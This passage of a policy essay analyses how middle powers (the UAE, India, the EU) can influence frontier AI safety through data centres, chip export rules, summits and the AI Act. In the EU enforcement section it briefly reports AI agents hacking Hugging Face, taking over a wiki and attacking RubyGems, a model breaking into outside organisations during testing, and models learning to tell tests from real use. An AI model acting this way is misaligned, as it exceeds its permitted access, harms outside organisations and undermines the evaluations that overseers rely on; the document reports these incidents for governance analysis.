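A data centre stands on the host's land, is subject to its laws and usually draws power from its electricity grid. The host government can send inspectors to count the chips and read the meters. It can cut off the power, cooling water or fibre-optic cables, or send police to occupy the building and take the machines. It can also attach conditions to a building permit or operating licence, such as a duty to report any training run above a certain size. In the UAE the state is also close to being the landlord, because Khazna, the company building the campus, belongs to G42.

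Host countries set their own rules for such projects. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) describes a supercomputer that G42 agreed in February 2026 to set up in India with Emirati money and American chips. It will be governed by Indian rules, including a requirement to store data inside the country. As the investor, the UAE accepted the sort of condition that it could set for projects at home.

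A host government's powers over a data centre are better suited to stopping work than to directing it. An inspector can see from the meter that 60,000 chips are drawing full power, but needs the operator's records to tell whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions. Seizing the building does not give the host the model either, because a careful operator keeps the trained parameters encrypted. If the police arrive, the operator can destroy the keys, cancel the host's access and move the work to another country.

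The chipmaker can then stop supplying software updates and spare parts. The US government has the strongest reply because it can refuse all further chips. At Stargate UAE's prices, the first 200 megawatts cost roughly $6 billion. A government that seized them would have machines that lose most of their value within about five years, and it would give up its chance of getting the other 4.8 gigawatts. The host gains leverage as the campus fills, because it could seize more American equipment. But if chips last five years, a full campus needs a gigawatt's worth of new ones each year, which must come from the same supplier.

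A Gulf government that wanted to support a frontier safety agreement could start with reporting rules. These place little burden on operators, and Washington would have little reason to punish a host country for asking about the size of training runs, unless it objected to third countries learning about American models.

### What the conditions protect

Most of the conditions on Gulf compute serve to keep chips and models away from China. G42 removed Huawei equipment, and the UAE gave up Chinese AI partners. The November 2025 licences set security and reporting requirements, and the October 2024 scheme covered physical and network security. The UAE's investments in American data centres were a payment and had no bearing on security.

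None of these terms requires anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities, limit a training run or tell another government when an AI agent breaks out of its test environment. Microsoft and G42's 2024 assurances came closest, since they mentioned responsible development, but they bound two companies and set no public standard. Biden's January 2025 rule would have controlled the export of some trained model parameters, which could have slowed the spread of dangerous models. The Commerce Department removed that control in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

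The Gulf deals leave the American companies free to train whatever they like in Abu Dhabi. American officials can still argue that keeping chips from China is itself a safety measure, and good security does make theft harder. The deals also count as a missed chance on the second test, whether a bloc's leader makes safety a condition of entry. Washington showed that it could make a hedging country abandon a whole set of suppliers, but it used that power for purposes other than safety. By granting licence-free access, it also gave up a convenient point at which to add a safety condition, because approved companies no longer apply for each shipment. It could still attach one to the UAE's trusted status, which it can withdraw.

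The Gulf governments appear not to have asked for safety terms either. They sought and received chips, and a tougher test for American models would have slowed the customers they were trying to attract.

### The rule on renting chips to Chinese companies

For years, Chinese companies could rent advanced American chips that they could not buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. The bureau held that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this view in 2014. A data centre in a third country could therefore let Chinese customers use chips that no one could lawfully ship to them without a licence.

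Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Officials decide applications case by case. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

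"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. Perkins Coie's figures imply about 15,800 TPP for a high-end GPU of early 2025, so the limit is around 760 such chips, or fewer newer ones. That is a small cluster by current standards, but in 100 days at peak speed it would perform about 6.5 × 10^24 operations on 16-bit numbers, or twice as many on 8-bit ones, close to the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. Morrison Foerster notes that the limit applies to linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing a cluster among several buildings.

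The rule also applies after the chips are delivered. If a host imports 10,000 GPUs for American customers and two years later rents 2,000 of them to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, the change of customer now requires a licence. Operators that were already selling above the limit to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.

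Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whoever the customer is, because the bureau sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The bureau also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it threatens them with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system.

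This makes it harder for a country that hedges to keep both sets of customers. It can still house Chinese companies on Chinese chips in a separate data centre, but the United States can veto who rents the best chips in quantity. Banks reacted within days. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, summarised a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion, for Asian data centres serving ByteDance and two other Chinese companies, faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. Nobody had reported a cancelled deal. The UAE has much less to lose because it has already given up its Chinese AI partners, but its licence-free status now depends on keeping them out.

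The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the rule's purpose as stopping companies from getting round existing export restrictions through third countries. The rule lists the harms it is meant to prevent, including improved weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. These are real dangers of advanced AI, but the rule treats them as dangers of Chinese access. Washington is less strict with China than this suggests. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) has considered some chip sales to China case by case, including sales of Nvidia's H200.

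The November rule makes it harder for Chinese developers to train models abroad that a treaty might forbid at home, but American developers can train in the UAE without a licence. If the United States and China agreed to cap training runs on their own soil, Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask about American training runs in the UAE. A cap would therefore have to apply to developers wherever they train.

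### War damage and the case for European partners

Gulf states presented themselves as safe places to put expensive equipment. In March 2026, after the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to Reuters, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a possible target, with a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

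Six people told Reuters that the Emirati authorities were revising the plan. The later phases will probably be a network of data centres around the country instead of one campus of 26 square kilometres. Officials were considering air defences and underground construction, with sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as military data. G42 said that work was progressing as planned. The war has raised the cost of hosting and reduced what the Gulf can offer, although it has also given Washington another reason to reward the UAE.

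Jesse Marks argues in *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI*, published by the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, that the attacks strengthen the case for working with Europe. Gulf investors can spread their risk by building in Europe, while European AI companies can fill Gulf data centres without the security worries that Chinese customers raise, which matters because American restrictions limit whom the Gulf may serve.

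Some of this is under way. In June 2026 MGX joined the French AI company Mistral and the French public investment bank in a plan for up to 3 gigawatts of data centres across France. In September the UAE announced a €40 billion package for Germany that includes about 1 gigawatt of new data centres. In the other direction, Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reported in October that Nebius, an Amsterdam-based cloud company, would rent capacity at a planned site on the Red Sea.

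The partnership would give the Gulf states customers and a little more freedom from American developers, but not from the American government, which controls the chips that both sides use. Its value for safety depends on the Europeans. A developer that sells in the EU must follow EU rules on its models wherever it trains them, so European developers renting data centres in the Gulf could still have some safety duties there. Neither side has presented this as a purpose of the partnership.

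### Competition between hosts

A host that requires safety measures may lose the data centre to one that does not. If Abu Dhabi required independent tests of every large model trained on its soil, Riyadh could offer the same electricity without the tests. Abu Dhabi could keep the requirement and still win the contract only if its site had advantages, such as cheaper power or earlier chip deliveries, that outweighed the burden of the tests on the developer. The UAE's licence-free status may give it such an advantage over Saudi Arabia, but other countries that Washington trusts have the same status.

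On China, however, hosts have competed by accepting stricter terms. The UAE gave up the most and received the best access. A proposal for a chip agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty predicted that large importers like these two would resent limits, yet both accepted conditions when chips depended on them. They did so because the US government controls the supply and cares about China. If it cared as much about testing models, hosts would probably compete to offer that too. The loose terms that worry critics originate in Washington, and a Gulf state that imposed its own tests would bear the burden of a stricter standard than its supplier wanted.

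There is no good evidence yet that the Gulf is a haven in the sense of the third test. No developer is known to have moved a training run there to avoid a safety rule at home. Cheap power and state capital are enough to explain the projects, and American developers face no cap on training at home. The Gulf would risk becoming a haven if the United States imposed one.

Large sites are hard to hide, and inspectors could learn more from one visit to a 5-gigawatt campus than from thousands of small clusters. Few companies build at this scale, and they all buy from the same chipmakers. The Iranian map showed the danger of being so easy to find, and a network of buildings, some underground, would be harder to inspect than one campus. But the network would still belong to a handful of operators, and the November rule already counts linked data centres as one. The greater difficulty is that inspectors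 would need a mandate, because current American rules lead officials to look for Chinese customers, not dangerous training runs.

The Gulf record on the first test is mildly encouraging. The UAE and Bahrain signed the Norwegian and Finnish call for human control of AI in September 2026, a day before Trump rejected any international scheme. Dependence on American chips therefore did not stop the UAE from departing from Washington's position. The UAE has not yet demanded human control from the companies on its own campus, where the demand would have more effect.

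## India: market size, engineers and diplomacy

Washington never forced India to make the choice it put to G42. Since 2018 India has had the trusted export status that the UAE gained in July 2026, and it works with both sides. In 2026 it joined the American-led Pax Silica and also chaired BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China and Russia. India has little spare state money, but it has 1.4 billion potential customers, millions of engineers and a growing number of sites for data centres. So far it has used these advantages mainly to ask for a larger share of AI's benefits.

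### Many users, little revenue

In February 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that 100 million Indians used ChatGPT each week, more than in any country except the United States. Indian users paid very little for it. Before OpenAI introduced a cheaper Indian plan in August 2025, the app-tracking firm Appfigures counted 29 million Indian downloads of the ChatGPT app over 90 days but only $3.6 million in spending. The new plan cost 399 rupees a month, about $4.40, and from November OpenAI gave new subscribers a free year. Google and Perplexity, an American AI search company, gave their paid plans to customers of India's two largest mobile networks.

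If one in twenty of those 100 million users paid the full 399 rupees every month, OpenAI would receive about $265 million a year before taxes and app-store fees. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, so these subscriptions would equal a little over 1 per cent of it.

AI companies' giveaways in India suggest that they value the country for the revenue it may bring later. Programmers there are also better customers than the average user, and Anthropic has called India the second-largest market for its AI model, Claude. Losing the Indian market would hurt these companies mostly in the future.

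Closing its market to American AI would hurt India immediately. In June 2020, after a deadly clash with Chinese troops on the border, India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps. TikTok had around 200 million Indian users, who could move to Instagram and YouTube. Users of American AI would have no replacement as good. Indian companies such as Sarvam build much smaller models, so Chinese open-weight models are the obvious substitute. India has not ruled them out. Its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said in January 2025 that Indian servers would host models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Still, a government that banned TikTok would probably hesitate to run public services on Chinese models. By the formula in section 2, the leverage from closing the whole market is therefore small and may be negative.

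A narrower condition would be more believable. For example, India could require companies that sell to its government to share safety test results, though it has not done so. This would cost the companies little and would not affect ordinary users.

India has worried about losing access to American AI models. In June 2026 Washington briefly cut foreign users off from Anthropic's best models. Seth (2026) reported in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’* that, according to New Delhi, Washington had pledged to keep access open. But Washington had just imposed the cut-off itself, and India would have little to retaliate with if Washington broke its pledge.

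### What a government can withhold when engineers leave

Many of the world's best AI researchers come from countries that build no frontier models. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) urges such countries to build models together. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. This measure is generous because it includes someone who left Chennai at 21 and has spent twenty years at Google.

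MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, compared where researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had studied and where they worked. About 5 per cent of the top fifth of researchers had taken their first degree in India. Only about one in five of the researchers from India worked there, up from almost none in 2019. American institutions employed 42 per cent of the top fifth, and Indian institutions employed about 1 per cent if the one-in-five share holds for that group. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 also found that more people with AI skills were leaving India than moving there.

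India is much stronger in ordinary software engineering. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, gained more than 5 million Indian users in 2025. But the Indian government does not control where these people work. India's emigration law has long required official clearance only for workers with little schooling going to certain countries, mostly in the Middle East, so graduates can leave freely. Banning engineers from leaving would anger them, and it would face a serious legal challenge because the Supreme Court in 1978 treated travel abroad as part of personal liberty.

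The United States has more control than India over the migration of Indian engineers to America. In the 2024 financial year, Indian-born workers received 71 per cent of approved H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled workers. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for workers outside the United States, initially for twelve months. American employers lost recruits and Indian engineers lost the chance to earn higher salaries, but the Indian government, which has usually been the side asking for more visas, gained nothing it could trade.

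Companies can respond by moving the work to India. According to the Indian industry body Nasscom and the consultancy Zinnov, foreign firms already had about 1,700 engineering and service centres there in 2024, with 1.9 million employees. These centres give the Indian government leverage, because it can tax them or restrict the data they handle. But threatening to do so would first endanger Indian jobs, and companies could move the work to Poland or Vietnam.

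Other middle powers, including Canada, France and Britain, also lose researchers to American companies. Their governments can offer money, visas and interesting work, which is how Britain persuaded people to leave leading AI companies for its AI Safety Institute. So talent helps a country build something but rarely helps it threaten anyone. Talent can still matter for an agreement, because safety research favours restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and verification would need many competent inspectors acceptable to both sides.

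India could supply some of them, and Tran names it as a possible mediator. India announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025, as a network of universities and research bodies, but neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have accepted the institute's results as a check on the other's models.

### Data centres and a tax holiday until 2047

American companies have promised large investments in India. In October 2025 Google announced $15 billion over five years for an AI centre in Visakhapatnam. In December Microsoft promised $17.5 billion by 2029, and Amazon more than $35 billion by 2030 across all its Indian businesses. Total pledges grew at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Fortune counted $200 billion, while Vaishnaw claimed more than $250 billion for infrastructure alone, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026).

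Most of the money pledged around the summit was Indian. The conglomerate Reliance promised $110 billion over seven years and its rival Adani $100 billion by 2035. Both plans depend on customers, electricity and chips that the companies do not yet have.

The government also gave up revenue to attract foreign firms. Its budget of 1 February 2026 exempted foreign cloud companies from Indian tax until 2047 on income from serving customers around the world from Indian data centres. They must sell to Indian customers through an Indian company, which pays tax in the normal way. If a foreign company buys data-centre services from its own Indian affiliate, the tax authorities will accept a profit of 15 per cent on the affiliate's costs without a dispute. These conditions cover sales arrangements, but the government could also have asked operators to report large training runs in return for two decades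 of tax relief.

The tax holiday may increase India's leverage later. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) advises middle powers to find a place in the AI supply chain that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off. If American companies served customers in Europe and Asia from data centres in Visakhapatnam, a dispute with India would disrupt their business well beyond India. However, the companies could still move much of that work elsewhere, and India does not yet have enough capacity for the threat to matter.

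The data centres need imported chips. Joshi cites a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which found that Nvidia supplied chips for 52 per cent of the national AI infrastructure projects it tracked around the world. The G42 supercomputer, which India and the UAE formalised when Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited Abu Dhabi in May, also needs imported chips. India's export status makes purchases easier but does not guarantee them, and Biden's January 2025 quotas covered India despite that status.

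### What India asks for

India's first priority in AI is cheap computing power. In March 2024 its government approved the IndiaAI Mission, a national AI programme with a budget of about $1.25 billion. By late 2025 the programme offered researchers and start-ups about 38,000 GPUs at a subsidised price of around 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. In a joint statement on trade in February 2026, India and the United States agreed to increase trade in GPUs and other data-centre equipment. These were India's most important trade talks, and they did not cover safety tests for models.

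India also wants poorer countries to have a bigger part in making the rules. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, argued for this in July 2026 at a UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reported that Singh asked for human oversight, respect for human rights and safeguards against misuse. He argued that developing countries must close their gaps in capacity before they can take a meaningful part in governance, and that the UN was the right place for the discussion.

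When India asks for a specific safeguard, it is usually against fake content. At the 2025 BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro, Modi called for global standards to verify that digital content is authentic, according to The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026). India has more than 900 million voters, and a convincing fake video can do harm there even if it was made without a frontier model.

### Guidelines instead of a law

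India's domestic policy has the same priorities. In November 2025 the IT ministry published AI governance guidelines that advised against a separate AI law for the time being. Officials would rely on existing laws, such as those on data protection and consumer rights, and fill gaps as they found them. One of the seven guiding principles is "innovation over restraint", which means that India should prefer responsible innovation to caution, other things being equal.

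India's AI governance guidelines list loss of control over AI systems and threats to national security among the risks. They propose a national database of AI incidents, a governance group drawn from several ministries and a role for the AI Safety Institute in testing. The database could feed the international reporting included in many proposals for a frontier safety agreement. But the guidelines depend largely on voluntary commitments by companies, and they do not set a capability or compute level at which a developer must stop.

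On 10 February 2026 the Indian government amended its internet rules to require platforms to label AI-generated images, audio and video, and to remove unlawful material within three hours of an official order. The changes took effect ten days later. India can evidently impose strict duties on American technology companies at short notice when it has domestic political reasons to do so, which suggests that its silence on frontier testing is due as much to its priorities as to weakness.

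### The New Delhi summit

India hosted the AI Impact Summit from 16 to 21 February 2026, the first in the series to be held in a developing country. BRICS Business Magazine's *The Indian Initiative* put attendance at about 600,000. At least 20 heads of state and government came, including Emmanuel Macron of France and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil. But attendees said fewer policymaking officials and executives were present than at earlier summits, according to *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026).

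The main result, the New Delhi Declaration, came out a day late, on the Saturday evening. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that it was the first summit text since Bletchley to be endorsed by both the United States and China. Britain, which like the United States had refused to sign in Paris, also endorsed it. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave the first official count, 88 countries and organisations. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) later published a list of 92: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

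The declaration has seven themes, which the organisers called chakras: access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, security and trust, science, social inclusion, skills, and energy efficiency. The signatories "take note" of a new initiative under most themes. For example, the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI promotes affordable access to basic AI resources, and the Trusted AI Commons collects tools and benchmarks that anyone can use. All of this is optional, and the word "voluntary" occurs ten times in about two pages.

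The declaration does not use the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". Its passage on security recognises the importance of secure systems, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation, but contains nothing on testing models before release, reporting incidents or keeping control of AI agents. The declaration also does not mention the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by more than 100 experts that the summit process had set up and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired. The report's second edition, published two weeks before the summit, found that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes safety tests less reliable.

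Frontier companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Sarvam made separate promises in New Delhi to publish anonymised findings on how people use AI and to improve evaluations in more languages and cultural settings. Better tests in Hindi or Tamil have some safety value, because safeguards that work in English can fail in languages that a developer has tested less. But the New Delhi promises did not extend the Seoul commitments on dangerous models.

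The summit series began to shift its focus away from safety before India took over. It started at Bletchley as the AI Safety Summit and became the AI Action Summit in Paris, where Modi was co-chair. BRICS Business Magazine quotes lawyers at Crowell & Moring who read the New Delhi summit's new name as a move from safety and regulation towards deployment and measurable results. The magazine adds that the organisers were responding to people tired of theoretical discussion about existential risk.

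India had a reasonable case for the shift. Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate, and their more immediate problem is that they lack the computing power, local-language data and trained people to use AI at all. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) quotes Vaishnaw on the aim of bringing AI services to "everyone in society". Countries with no stake in the technology also have little reason to send good people to talks about its dangers. An agreement that a few rich states wrote for everyone else would struggle for support, and the summit included many governments that Bletchley had left out.

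Critics replied that countries signed the declaration because it required nothing of them. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI, told AFP that the promises were not entirely inconsequential, but that governments should build on them with binding law. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which focuses on the power of technology companies, called the promises generic. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI", but the United States still endorsed the declaration.

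Russell's complaint is the stronger one where a frontier safety agreement is concerned. The case for development explains why the summit added that subject, but not why it had to drop safety. A poor country has a good deal to fear from an AI system that can break into hospitals or banks, and fewer specialists to repair the damage. One text can cover both subjects, as the Norwegian and Finnish text did seven months later. India might answer that neither Washington nor Beijing would have signed such a text in February, and Kratsios's remark supports that answer for Washington. But a text covering both subjects might have been worth more, even with fewer signatories.

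### Absent from the Call, outside WAICO

Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, told the New Delhi summit that the world urgently needed common rules, according to a digest by India's Press Information Bureau. In September 2026 Orpo was one of the first 22 leaders to sign the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Sixteen of the countries that signed the Call had also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as had the EU. India had not signed the Call, which remained open to others.

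The Indian government does not appear to have explained its absence. Much of the Call matches India's stated aims, including human oversight, access to scientific expertise for countries in all regions, and a UN process that might lead to an international institution. The demand for mandatory testing before release with independent evaluators fits least well, since India's own guidelines leave most safeguards voluntary. The government might also worry about an institution that convenes states when a model crosses a capability threshold, because it hopes Indian companies will reach those thresholds one day.

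Ties to the United States or China are a weaker explanation. The UAE, Singapore and Australia signed the Call while belonging to Pax Silica, and South Africa and Kazakhstan signed it after joining China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Relations with Washington might still have mattered more to India than to these countries, because India had a trade deal to protect. Two months later, India joined another American-led pact on AI infrastructure and supply chains, the San Francisco Declaration (Deccan Chronicle, *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

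When China proposed WAICO in 2025, Indian officials spoke of a "calibrated" response, according to Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China’s Global AI Body*. They were open to a regional declaration that welcomed wider cooperation, including WAICO, as long as it did not commit India to join. India was not among the 29 countries that signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026.

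The Week's commentator, a fellow at a research centre in Kochi, suggested that India stayed out because of security concerns and discomfort with a body that presents itself as an alternative to Western rules. The founders also include Pakistan, India's main rival. India wants to lead the developing countries itself, and joining would have made it a junior member of an organisation headquartered in China. Xavier goes further in *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order*, presenting India as the natural anchor of a democratic alternative to China's technology model. Singh's insistence on the UN as the forum gives India a polite reason to refuse any rival body.

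### Chairing BRICS

This left India in an odd position when it hosted the BRICS leaders in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September 2026. The group's other four early members, Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa, had all joined WAICO. The Week's commentator had wondered whether India would still have enough influence on AI.

India kept BRICS discussions of AI focused on development. In June its science academy convened counterparts from ten countries to discuss shared computing infrastructure and multilingual models (*INSA convenes BRICS Science Academies Forum on AI for sustainable development*, 2026). The BRICS leaders' declaration in September called for better access to AI resources, trustworthy technology and cooperation to "mitigate potential risks". webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026) reports that the declaration also covers electricity grids,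 health, education, and fair payment for the owners of works that companies use to train AI. In finance, where the danger is more immediate, the leaders supported annual cyber exercises.

The leaders congratulated India on its February summit and acknowledged the Shanghai conference at which China had launched WAICO, but the reported passages do not name WAICO. This looks like a compromise between a host that had stayed outside WAICO and guests who had joined it, though the drafting history is not public. *BRICS Summit 2026* (Dash, 2026) reports that Modi also warned the meeting about the "weaponisation of technology and critical minerals". The phrase could apply to China's restrictions on rare earths as easily as to America's restrictions on chips.

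The leaders committed to carrying out the 2025 BRICS statement on AI governance. It supports mitigating risks, but under national regulation and with respect for sovereignty, which would be hard to reconcile with foreign inspections of data centres.

India's record gives little sign that siding with a bloc silenced a government that had wanted limits, which section 2 treated as a warning sign under the first test. India signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, but the move towards development was well under way in Paris, a year before India joined Pax Silica. On the second test, no safety condition is known to have come with that membership or with the chips. India could do most on the fifth test, because few other governments can bring Xi to a summit in September and sign a technology pact with Washington in November. So far the texts it has carried between the two sides contain no frontier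 safety measure for either to accept or refuse, which is closer to Tran's strategy of delay than to mediation.

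## The European Union: safety rules as a condition of market access

India asked little of the American companies that wanted its users, but the European Union legally requires companies to meet safety duties if they sell a frontier model to its roughly 450 million people. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the best available test of whether conditions on market access can change how American and Chinese companies build AI.

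### What the AI Act requires

The Act's strictest duties for developers cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose abilities or reach could cause large-scale harm in the EU. A model falls into this class if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, unless its developer persuades the European Commission, the EU's executive, that it does not belong there. The Commission can also add a model to the class because of its abilities. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission can change the criteria, including the threshold, as the technology develops.

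Article 55, part of which appears in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires developers of these models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models and their hardware from intruders.

No official has to approve a model before release, and the Act does not cap computing power or ability. But the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. A structured dialogue usually comes first, in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,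 whichever is higher. At the rate OpenAI was earning at the end of 2025, 3 per cent would be about $600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model.

### The Code of Practice

The Act's wording is general, so independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice that turns it into specific steps. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code was published on 10 July 2025, and the Commission accepts it as an adequate way to comply. Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework stating which risks it will not accept, and reports on each new model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Each report must cover four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The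 Code usually calls for outside evaluators. It also sets deadlines for a first incident report, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The first companies to sign the Code included 26 firms, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral (Kroet, 2025). Anthropic also signed. xAI accepted only the safety chapter and, according to TechInformed, criticized the rest as overreach. Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025).

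Meta must still obey the Act, but it has to show its compliance in other ways. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) expected companies that signed the code to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

TechInformed also found no Chinese companies on the first list. The Act covers any models these companies sell or release in the EU, but the Commission has less leverage over them. Companies such as DeepSeek earn little in Europe, and their models are open-weight, so no regulator can recall copies already downloaded. European market pressure therefore falls mostly on American companies, which makes it less useful for an agreement that China must also join.

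### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Days before its enforcement powers began, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face. The AI Office was small for the job. Pisonero Hernández put it at 140 staff, 40 of them working on safety, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in the evaluation unit.

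The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen reports that they went to more than 30 developers, mainly those not already in informal contact with the office. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

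Incident reporting has been patchy. In May 2026 thousands of OpenAI agents took over a German-language wiki. OpenAI reported the incident, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover of a German* (2026), but the Commission would not tell journalists when it received the report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that the company filed no formal report on another incident, in which its agents attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. Euractiv adds that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

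On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said Brussels could recall models in extreme cases. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose own model had broken into three outside organisations during testing, then handed over documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. In November the Commission asked for more, including how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies, and it had not announced a fine or a restriction on either company.

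The investigations may depend on an exemption. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Lawyers told reporters in October that the Act therefore did not cover the summer's tests. But Article 55 refers to risks from the "development" of models as well as their sale and use, and Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's case looks stronger for a model already on sale than for one that has never been released. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. If the lawyers are right, a company could avoid the Act's safety duties on its most dangerous model by using it only for its own research.

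### When a company complies everywhere

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules abroad without a treaty the "Brussels effect". A company that wants European customers must follow European rules, and it will often follow them everywhere if that costs less than maintaining separate versions. The effect is strongest when a product is hard to divide by region. Security for a model's parameters is hard to divide, because a thief who steals them in California can use them in Europe. Filters on a model's answers are easier to divide, since a company can switch them on for European users alone.

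A hypothetical developer deciding how to respond to the EU's rules has annual revenue of $50 billion, $10 billion of it from the EU, and keeps 40% as profit. Leaving the EU would cost it $4 billion a year in profit, but it could recover half of that by selling the spare computing power to customers elsewhere, for a net loss of $2 billion. Tests, documents and security would cost $100 million a year, and a separate European version would cost another $300 million.

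In the first hypothetical case, the rules would annoy few customers outside Europe, so applying them worldwide would lose only $50 million in profit. In the second, the EU bans a popular feature, and removing it worldwide would lose 5 per cent of the $40 billion in sales outside Europe, reducing profit by $800 million. The table leaves out sales lost inside Europe because they are the same whether the company complies there or everywhere. The last row applies the mild rule from the first case to a small country that brings in $500 million a year, where leaving would cost the company only $100 million on the same assumptions.

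| Rule | Comply everywhere | Comply only there | Leave | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU requires tests and security | $150m | $400m | $2,000m | Comply everywhere |
| EU bans a popular feature | $900m | $400m | $2,000m | Comply only in Europe |
| Small country requires tests and security | $150m | $400m | $100m | Leave |

A company that has already paid for the tests the EU requires can sell in a small country with the same rule at almost no extra cost. Countries that borrow from the AI Act, as Brazil partly does in its AI bill, can therefore require more testing than companies would pay for to enter those markets alone.

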